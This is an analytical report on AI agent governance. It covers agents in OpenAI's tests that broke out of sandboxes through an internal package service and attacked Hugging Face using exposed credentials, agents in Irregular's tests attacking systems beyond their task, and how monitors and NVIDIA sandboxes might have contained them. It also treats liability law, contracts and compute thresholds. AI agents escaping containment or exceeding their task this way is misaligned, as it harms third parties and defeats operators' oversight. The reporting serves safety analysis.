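OpenAI argues that its customers face much less risk than the July tests suggest. In preliminary experiments after the breach, it repeated the hacking test with the harness and instructions that customers get in Codex. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself after it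 knew what had gone wrong, and safeguards that catch a known attack may miss a new one.

The known cases are also only some of those that occurred. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old records, which an enterprise that keeps no such records can't do. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that leading developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them from testing and experiments. That number probably includes many trivial events, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of runs.

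The incidents show that capable agents can find gaps their operators have overlooked, and that operators may take weeks to notice. They provide much less evidence about how developers, vendors and enterprises share control in everyday work, because in the Hugging Face case OpenAI filled all three roles, and in Irregular's tests no enterprise was using the agent for its own business.

### What the developers changed

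Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It also delayed training runs for its frontier models.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a "temporary halt in AI training". In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower pause. It had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with external cyber evaluations.

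In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused again. Tom's Hardware describes this as a halt to the training of new models, but OpenAI limited the pause to its most capable models. The developers acted voluntarily and chose what to stop and when to resume. Their leaders' wider calls to slow down AI development are a separate issue.

The lasting changes concern who must act on an alarm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour. Teams that receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return, which suggests these powers were not clear enough before.

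The new procedure was soon put to use on 20 September, when a training run continued for hours after an alert. OpenAI reacted much faster than it had in July, but still more slowly than the procedure allows if the alert was classed as serious. OpenAI says it is working on a system that automatically ends a test when the people on call don't respond.

Irregular has promised to add more human checks, agree on a clearer written record of each test's set-up with the customer, and check before each run that fictional names don't match real ones. The written record is the most important because it directly addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic.

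### Could NVIDIA's software have stopped the breach?

NVIDIA claims that its software could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, and The Free Press Journal reported this with some caveats. Whether the claim is true depends on where the software would have run and who would have installed it.

OpenAI would have had to install OpenShell, because the agents ran on its machines. Hugging Face could have used it to confine its own agents, but not OpenAI's. To meet NVIDIA's conditions, OpenAI would have had to put each agent in a sandbox before the tests began and find every route out of it.

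OpenAI already had sandboxes and network restrictions, but it failed to find all the routes out. The agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, and they got out through previously unknown flaws in it. With OpenShell, the agents would still have needed packages, and OpenAI would probably have put the same service on the list of permitted destinations. Narrow rules might have kept the agents from leaving each other messages there, if an operator had set the rules to block violations and not just log them. But a sandbox around the agent doesn't control what a compromised service outside the sandbox does with its own internet connection. OpenAI would have had to confine that service separately.

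OpenShell can hide only the credentials that an operator gives it, which weakens the other obvious argument for NVIDIA's claim, that OpenShell keeps credentials away from agents. In this case, the agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the public internet.

NVIDIA's strictest security profile, which the company recommends for attack tests and unguarded models, would have offered better protection. It blocks all communication by default and quarantines agents automatically. If OpenAI had applied it fully and loaded the necessary packages in advance, the agents would not have had the route they used to get out. OpenAI could also have closed that route with its own tools. Since the breach, it has removed the package service from the test environment and added two independent layers of network controls.

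Sentry has a stronger claim in one respect, because an automatic quarantine would not have depended on human judgement. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 27 June, but people decided to let the test go on. However, NVIDIA announced Sentry only in late September, and OpenAI would have needed machines with the right NVIDIA processors. Hacking tests are also difficult to monitor automatically. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to carry out in such a test. If Sentry had done the same, it would have interrupted the tests constantly, and the operators would have had good reason to make it less sensitive.

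NVIDIA's software could have stopped the breach if OpenAI had also confined the package service or done without it. A product that blocks connections by default would have been more useful in Irregular's tests, where the internet connection was open and the agents didn't need an unknown flaw to get online. Irregular ran those machines, so it would have had to install the product, and somebody would have had to keep the connection closed. Irregular says that some of its tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those tests, it would have had to list the permitted sites, and the agents could not have reached the real website that shared the fictional target's name unless someone had added it to the list.

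## How contracts, standards and laws divide responsibility

After the break-ins during its tests, Irregular promised its customers a clearer written record of how each test is set up. Cloud computing has had a rough equivalent for years, called the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the service, so it is at fault if burglars get into the data centre. The customer secures its own use of the service and is responsible if, for example, it leaves a folder of invoices open to the internet.

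### Shared responsibility for agents

AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to agents unchanged. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and how much that covers depends on which service it uses, how sensitive its data is and which laws apply to it. Under this model, AWS would be at fault if its policy engine ignored a customer's rule against paying unknown accounts, but the customer would be at fault if it had never written the rule.

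Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides responsibility for AI into three layers. The platform layer contains the infrastructure, the AI model and built-in safety controls. The application layer covers how an application is configured and which data and plugins it can use. The usage layer covers what employees do with the system and how the organisation oversees them. Microsoft says the split depends on the type of service, so a customer that builds its own application takes on more responsibility than one that buys a finished product. For agents in Security Copilot, its security product, Microsoft describes autonomy as something the customer grants, and the customer's administrator sets each agent's identity.

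NVIDIA's September post on its safety platform comes with an AI-generated summary that lists shared responsibility as one of five principles and names labs, enterprises and hardware providers as the parties. Help Net Security reported that NVIDIA intends the platform to keep agents within limits set by the organisations that use them. Enterprises therefore have to decide on those limits.

| Company | How it divides the work | What the provider handles | What the enterprise handles |
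|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The service and its use | Infrastructure and the agent service itself | Settings, data and legal compliance |
| Microsoft | Platform, application and usage | The platform, and more in finished products | Usage and oversight, plus any application it builds |
| NVIDIA | Labs, enterprises and hardware providers | Technology that enforces the limits | The limits |

The three companies treat the model differently when they divide responsibility. Microsoft includes it in the platform, so a customer deals with one provider for both the model and the machines. NVIDIA treats the labs that train models as a separate party. Amazon divides responsibility between AWS and its customer, which leaves no obvious place for an outside model developer. For example, if the invoice agent runs Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's service and accepts a forged invoice as real, the infrastructure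 has worked and the customer may have followed every instruction in the manual.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises advice Amazon gave the US government, recommends that customers rely on fixed controls outside the model rather than on the model itself. NVIDIA recommends the same. This is good engineering advice, but it also benefits Amazon, which sells such controls. It makes customers responsible for a model's mistakes because they wrote the limits that failed to catch them.

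AWS also recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent starts a financial transaction. The company using the agent could later let it pay certain kinds of invoice alone, once its recorded recommendations consistently match the clerk's decisions. AWS concedes that too many requests lead people to approve reflexively, which shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". It tells organisations to avoid this by reserving human approval for decisions with serious consequences, so the company also becomes responsible for designing the clerk's job.

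Some duties don't fit well in any of the lists. AWS wants organisations to retest their agents after a model update, but the model developer decides when the model changes, and an enterprise may not know what to look for. Detecting fraud that affects many companies at once is even harder to assign. On Amazon Bedrock, neither AWS nor the model developer accesses customers' prompts and responses. This protects confidential invoices, but it also means neither company would notice forty agents sending money to the same new account. A bank might notice, but none of the lists includes banks.

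NVIDIA's August post listed unclear boundaries as a common weakness of agent systems, by which it meant that rules are scattered across prompts, harnesses and runtimes until nobody can find the authoritative version. Written responsibilities can become scattered in the same way when a company buys its model, runtime and management software from three suppliers, each with its own diagram of responsibilities.

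The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is one attempt at a common list of who is accountable across the whole chain of companies behind an AI system. The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved it in May. A customer could use it as a checklist when negotiating a contract, but it doesn't bind a supplier that hasn't agreed to it.

A provider's description of how responsibility is divided doesn't bind a court either. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, reads Microsoft's approach to Agent 365 as making the enterprise the owner of whatever its agents do "under human authority", and calls this position reasonable but not settled. The phrase is less clear when an agent starts work at night because an email has arrived than when a clerk tells it to pay an invoice.

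### What a supplier's contract covers

A contract can decide who pays for a loss, while a shared responsibility model only describes who should do what. In their standard commercial terms in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS each limited their total liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. A company that had spent 1,200 euros on a model over the year could therefore recover at most 1,200 euros of its 4,900 euro loss, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract.

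An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of outsiders' claims against the customer. The developers' indemnities mainly covered intellectual property, such as claims that the model's output infringed copyright. They wouldn't cover a payment to a fraudster, because that is the customer's own loss and doesn't involve intellectual property.

The terms also made customers responsible for their agents' actions, mostly without mentioning agents. OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for judging whether a model's output was suitable for their purposes. AWS made them responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they had authorised it. Companies wrote clauses like these for text that people would read and accounts that people would use. They suit agents poorly, because an agent acts on the model's output before anyone can evaluate it.

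A large bank can negotiate a higher liability cap or a specific promise about its agents, while a small company usually gets the standard terms. Free software such as OpenShell gives the small company even less protection, because open-source licences normally exclude any warranty and there are no fees on which to base a cap. National law may override a cap, for example where the supplier caused the harm deliberately.

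### The EU AI Act assigns duties by role

The EU AI Act regulates the safety of AI products, and most of its duties depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. A company that builds an invoice agent on another company's model and then uses the agent can be both its provider and its deployer, while the model's developer is the provider of the model.

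| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data | Since August 2025 for new models |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The above, plus test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 for new models |
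| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, have the system assessed before sale, and report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs and report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

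Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the company with the invoices would have few duties under the Act even after those dates. If its agent writes to people outside the company, the Act may require that they be told they are dealing with an AI system. The Act does not require the company to set a payment limit or keep a list of approved accounts.

A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that role for that system but must still cooperate with the new provider, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk one. For the underlying model, the European Commission uses a separate test based on how much computing power the modification took. Few companies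 that adapt a model for invoices would meet it.

The rule on changed purposes is hard to apply to agents. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. That works for software that only screens job applicants, but the user of a general agent sets its purpose task by task. Suppose the finance department is hiring, and the clerk asks the invoice agent to rank forty applications. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so on a strict reading the clerk's request has changed the system's purpose and made the company the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to have had it assessed before use.

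That reading can be disputed, because a single request is a strange reason to treat a company as a manufacturer, and the agent's provider may have expected customers to use it this way. But if the clerk's request doesn't change the system's purpose, and the provider described only a general assistant, then nobody has prepared the system for a use that the Act treats as dangerous. The company can avoid the problem by denying the agent access to applications, so the answer again depends on a permission setting.

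Infrastructure vendors have no role of their own in the Act. A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components that gives it the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, and the exemption would probably cover OpenShell. An enterprise that wanted evidence from NVIDIA about how well the sandbox works would have to ask for it in a contract.

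### What American law adds

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the developer that trained the invoice agent's model, a consultant who adapted it and the company that used it. A vendor that supplied only a sandbox may fall outside the law, since a sandbox is ordinary software that makes no autonomous decisions.

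AB 316 doesn't make any of these parties liable by itself. The person suing still has to show that the defendant did something wrong and that this led to the harm. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame. The law prevents a court from treating the agent as an independent wrongdoer, but it doesn't specify how responsibility is divided among the people and companies involved.

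New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only the largest developers of frontier models, identified partly by the computing power they use for training. They must publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. The act is aimed at catastrophes, and a misdirected payment would fall far short of its definition of an incident. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so an enterprise couldn't enforce it in court.

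Congress may go further after the November elections. According to Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours strict regulation, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and "kill switches" might win majorities that large. Incident reports would help companies like Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had attacked them. None of the measures he lists would settle who pays for an ordinary company's losses.

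Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, pointed instead to existing law, citing civil and criminal liability over rogue agents. Huang said that labs would have to close if their experiments were unsafe. He also called the fears about frontier labs a "distraction" but said he did not oppose regulation.

Huang's argument works best for cases like the July breach, where one company ran the agents and an identifiable victim suffered the damage. Criminal law is less useful, because many computer crimes require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Civil liability also depends on the victim learning who did it, which took nine days in Hugging Face's case and far longer in others. This approach favors Huang's company, NVIDIA, because it supplies the equipment, while the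 labs and enterprises operate the agents.

### Voluntary standards and what developers disclose

Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing its conduct with normal practice in its industry, so a voluntary standard can affect who pays damages. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is handling standards work on agents. On 8 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for advice on securing agents, according to a reply from CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies. In February, CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards, which includes work on identity and authorisation.

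The replies to NIST's request for information show what the eventual guidance may look like. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists CCIA among at least eight business groups that urged voluntary guidance. One, which represents app developers, warned that rules written for the largest cloud companies could shut out small ones. Google asked for tests designed for agents. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and said current agents don't meet that standard. Anthropic (2026) called NIST's questions urgent.

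The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made one of the more concrete proposals in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It suggests a technical architecture for supervising agents while they run, intervening and reporting incidents. If NIST adopted something like this, a company that ran agents without any way to stop them would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care.

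Singapore already has a framework for agents, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026. It is also voluntary, but it gives more detail than the American documents on who inside an organisation should do what. Under the framework, a company should first limit what its agents can access, then make named people accountable for them, add technical controls and teach users what the agents can and can't do. Companies should also define outside suppliers' duties in their contracts, and watch for reviewers who approve everything because the system is usually right. The organisation that uses an agent remains accountable for the agent's actions. In the invoice example, a manager should have approved the 5,000-euro limit before the first payment, and somebody should check whether the clerk still reads the requests.

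This kind of accountability assumes that the enterprise can judge what it is buying, but the 2025 AI Agent Index suggests that it often can't. The index, which academic researchers compile from public information, covered 30 agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside tests for 23. Some developers may share results privately with large customers, and several published more in 2026, as OpenAI did for Astra. But a small company asking whether its supplier took reasonable care would often have had little information except the supplier's marketing.

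### When a platform refuses another company's agent

All these arrangements concern companies that have agreed to work together or at least know about each other, but an agent also visits websites whose owners never agreed to deal with it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service.

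Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, because Amazon had not given permission even if its customers had. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that order. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

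The appeals court asked who had entered Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the answer step by step:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.
3. The user's computer carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

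Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon using a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, agreed, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

Amazon had objected that the Assistant was more than a passive browser feature, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes that the judges found little or no earlier case law on responsibility for agents, and concludes that a developer isn't responsible for an agent's activity just because it built the agent and supplies instructions.

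The ruling is narrower than that lesson suggests, because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws, on the evidence so far. Cooley adds that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The court stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The invoice agent differs from the Assistant on both points, because it runs in a data centre and may connect directly to a supplier's website while the clerk is asleep. Its developer or cloud provider therefore can't count on the same outcome.

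Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A district judge dismissed parts of it. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads could go ahead. Under the reasoning of the August ruling, the outcome of those claims may depend largely on whether the mobile version also routes everything through the user's device.

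*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September without waiting for the courts, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them.

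Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly reasonable, because a site that can't recognise an agent can't hold anybody responsible for it. The AI Agent Index found that most of the agents it covered had no documented practice of telling websites or other people by default that they were AI. But Constantin reports that Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which help it sell, so it has a commercial reason to keep them out. If a few large platforms are allowed to refuse any agent, they also decide which companies' agents are useful.

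The ruling creates a risk for enterprises, because if the user is the one who accesses a website, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. If a supplier's portal forbids agents, a company whose invoice agent logs in could lose its account, even though the company's own policy engine permitted every step.

### Who pays for the forged invoice

The forged invoice for 4,900 euros broke none of the company's rules. Suppose the company is in the euro area, built the agent on a developer's model and runs it on a cloud vendor's service. Suppose also that it owed a supplier 4,900 euros and the fraudster changed only the account number. The company must normally still pay the supplier, because money sent to a stranger doesn't settle the debt.

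| Party | Why it might have to pay | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Took the money | Somebody has to find the fraudster while the money is still there |
| Bank | Failed to check the name against the account number | It owes nothing for this if it gave a proper warning |
| Developer | Supplied a model that believed the forgery | Liability cap, and the company's duty to judge the output |
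| Infrastructure vendor | Supplied the policy engine | The engine applied the company's rules correctly |
| Company | Gave the agent the right to pay | It keeps any loss that it can't pass on |

If the company can't recover its money from the fraudster, its best chance is the bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if it doesn't. A bank that skips the check can owe a refund. Business customers may opt out of the check when they submit many payments in one file, and a company might well set up an agent that pays forty invoices a day to submit them that way. If the bank sent a warning and the agent ignored it, the company would probably bear the loss. The company should therefore set the payment tool to stop at every such warning and wait for the clerk.

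EU payment law generally makes banks refund unauthorised payments, so the company might argue that it never authorised the payment because an outsider's text led the agent to make it. But the company gave the agent its credentials and the right to pay up to 5,000 euros, so a bank would reply that the agent did what the company had allowed. Lawmakers had stolen cards and passwords in mind, and it remains unsettled how the law applies to an agent that is deceived while using valid credentials.

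A company that loses money because of defective software can't claim compensation under the EU's new product liability directive. The directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged private property and lost data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so the company has to rely on its contracts and the ordinary law of its own country.

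In California, AB 316 would prevent the company from defending itself against the supplier's claim for 4,900 euros by arguing that its agent had acted autonomously. It would also prevent the developer from making that argument about its model if the company sued. But the developer could still point out that the company had set no rule on account numbers, and could rely on the cap in the contract. Californian courts are also reluctant to allow a negligence claim over a purely financial loss when the two sides have a contract that covers the matter. The company's legal fees would exceed 4,900 euros long before a judge considered these questions.

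Hardly anyone has to report the payment. The EU AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events such as deaths, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the payment doesn't qualify, and it is far too small for New York's law. If the agent had also sent out the supplier list, with the names and addresses of sole traders, the company might have to notify the data protection authority. The company may report the payment to the police and its bank to try to get the money back, but it has no general duty to tell the developer, even though other companies are using the developer's model to read invoices from the same fraudster.

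## Governing compute through thresholds, cloud customers and chips

Compute governance focuses on the chips and data centres behind AI agents because they are much easier to find than the agents themselves. No regulator could watch every agent that pays invoices, and the companies that run such agents rarely have to report mistakes.

### Why hardware became a point of control

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public, but somebody has to manufacture each chip, ship it and supply it with electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is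 excludable, because a government can keep a chip from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because chips and operations are easy to count. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply chain, especially chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

According to Sastry and colleagues, governments can use these properties in three ways. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for example through a register of chips or reports from cloud companies. Allocation means steering compute towards some uses and away from others, or changing the overall pace of progress. Enforcement means making sure rules are followed, for instance with hardware that blocks a risky training run until several parties agree to it. The 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed widely about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

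The listed properties are also weaker in practice. An inspector can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a data centre used to train a new model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips and countries a reason to make their own. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that careless rules could expose private data and trade secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. They recommend not regulating small-scale computing.

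Governments and companies have adopted only some of these ideas.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers whose training runs exceed a threshold | Law in the EU and California |
| Licences for exporting advanced AI chips | American law |
| Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese and certain other companies | American law since 19 November, under an interim rule |
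| Identity checks on all foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposal |
| NVIDIA's location checks at specialised AI cloud companies outside the US | Company practice, announced without a start date |
| Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act, Remote Access Security Act | Bills in Congress |
| Limits or off switches built into chips | Research proposals |

### Counting the operations in a training run

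For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in training:

```
training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Parameters are the model's weights, and training tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those parameters.

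A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 70 days to train the model.

This model is well above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra duties, including testing. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the same category.

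The same model would reach only about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, so it would trigger no duties under that law. A developer above the threshold has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model could still cross the threshold after its first training run.

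Both laws rely on developers to do this arithmetic themselves. Neither makes the cloud company or the chip maker confirm the result.

### What a threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as the example would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 6 × 10^24 the year after. The second figure is below the EU's threshold, so the presumption would no longer apply, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

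Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the total is only 58% of the threshold. If the text came from a competitor's model, the developer might not know how much compute to add.

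A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model's inference compute would equal its training compute after 60 trillion tokens. Many recent models give better answers when they reason for longer, and agents call the model at every step. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much inference their users can afford.

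NVIDIA rejected compute thresholds for its own products. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that the company scores a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score decides its category. They call these factors "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds", though they concede that such a simple method has problems with reliability. NVIDIA sells the compute that thresholds measure, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a different measure.

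NVIDIA's method would single out the invoice agent even if it ran on a small model, whereas a compute threshold would not. Financial services score only 2 for use, but an agent that acts without a user's approval scores 5 for autonomy, the top category, and an independent committee would have to approve it. However, Simkin and colleagues designed the scheme for a company that rates its own products and knows what they are for. A regulator who applied it to other companies would depend on those companies' descriptions of their products, and the people who train a general model often don't know what customers will do with it.

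Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 compute paper, and Leonie Koessler replied to such criticism the same year. They argued that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer study. A developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. This is a good defence of the EU's design, in which the threshold leads to testing and the developer can contest the result. However, the threshold doesn't catch models that fall below it, such as a small model specialised in a dangerous task. It also has to change as methods improve. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

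### What a cloud company can check

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could therefore check the developers' figures. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues propose four jobs for these companies: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers claim, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

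A cloud company could do this without reading its customer's data, because it already knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A bill for 10,000 H100s over 70 days implies a run of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips were busy with training. A developer that reported a tenth of this total would need to explain the difference. Traffic between the chips can help distinguish training from inference, because chips that train one model together constantly exchange data.

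A customer could hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud companies, although training across distant sites is slower and harder. Several of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no outside cloud provider that could check them. Cutting off a customer's access would stop a suspicious training run, but it could also stop the customer's products if they run on the same cloud.

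In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model. The rule was still a proposal when the administration changed a year later. The customer checks that became law in 2026 have the narrower aim of keeping Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

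### The November rule on renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing, because it ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could apparently rent abroad the chips they could not import. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

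BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

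Suppose a Japanese data centre orders servers, and a company with a parent in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 H100s from it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. If the Chinese customer arrives a year after delivery, the data centre itself needs a licence. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but operators must report using the exemption.

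The limit suits its purpose fairly well. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than two and a half years to train the example model, and about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold. A customer could still use them to adapt an existing model or run a large number of agents. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share resources or workloads, so a customer can't easily avoid the limit by splitting one model's training between them. For inference, a customer might get round it by renting from several unconnected operators, because agents don't all need to run in the same place.

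The rule is poorly suited to controlling dangerous AI in general, because it depends on who owns the customer and hardly at all on what the customer computes. A British company could train a reckless model in the same Japanese data centre without a licence, while a harmless Chinese research project might need one. In its announcement, BIS (2026) states the narrower aim of stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

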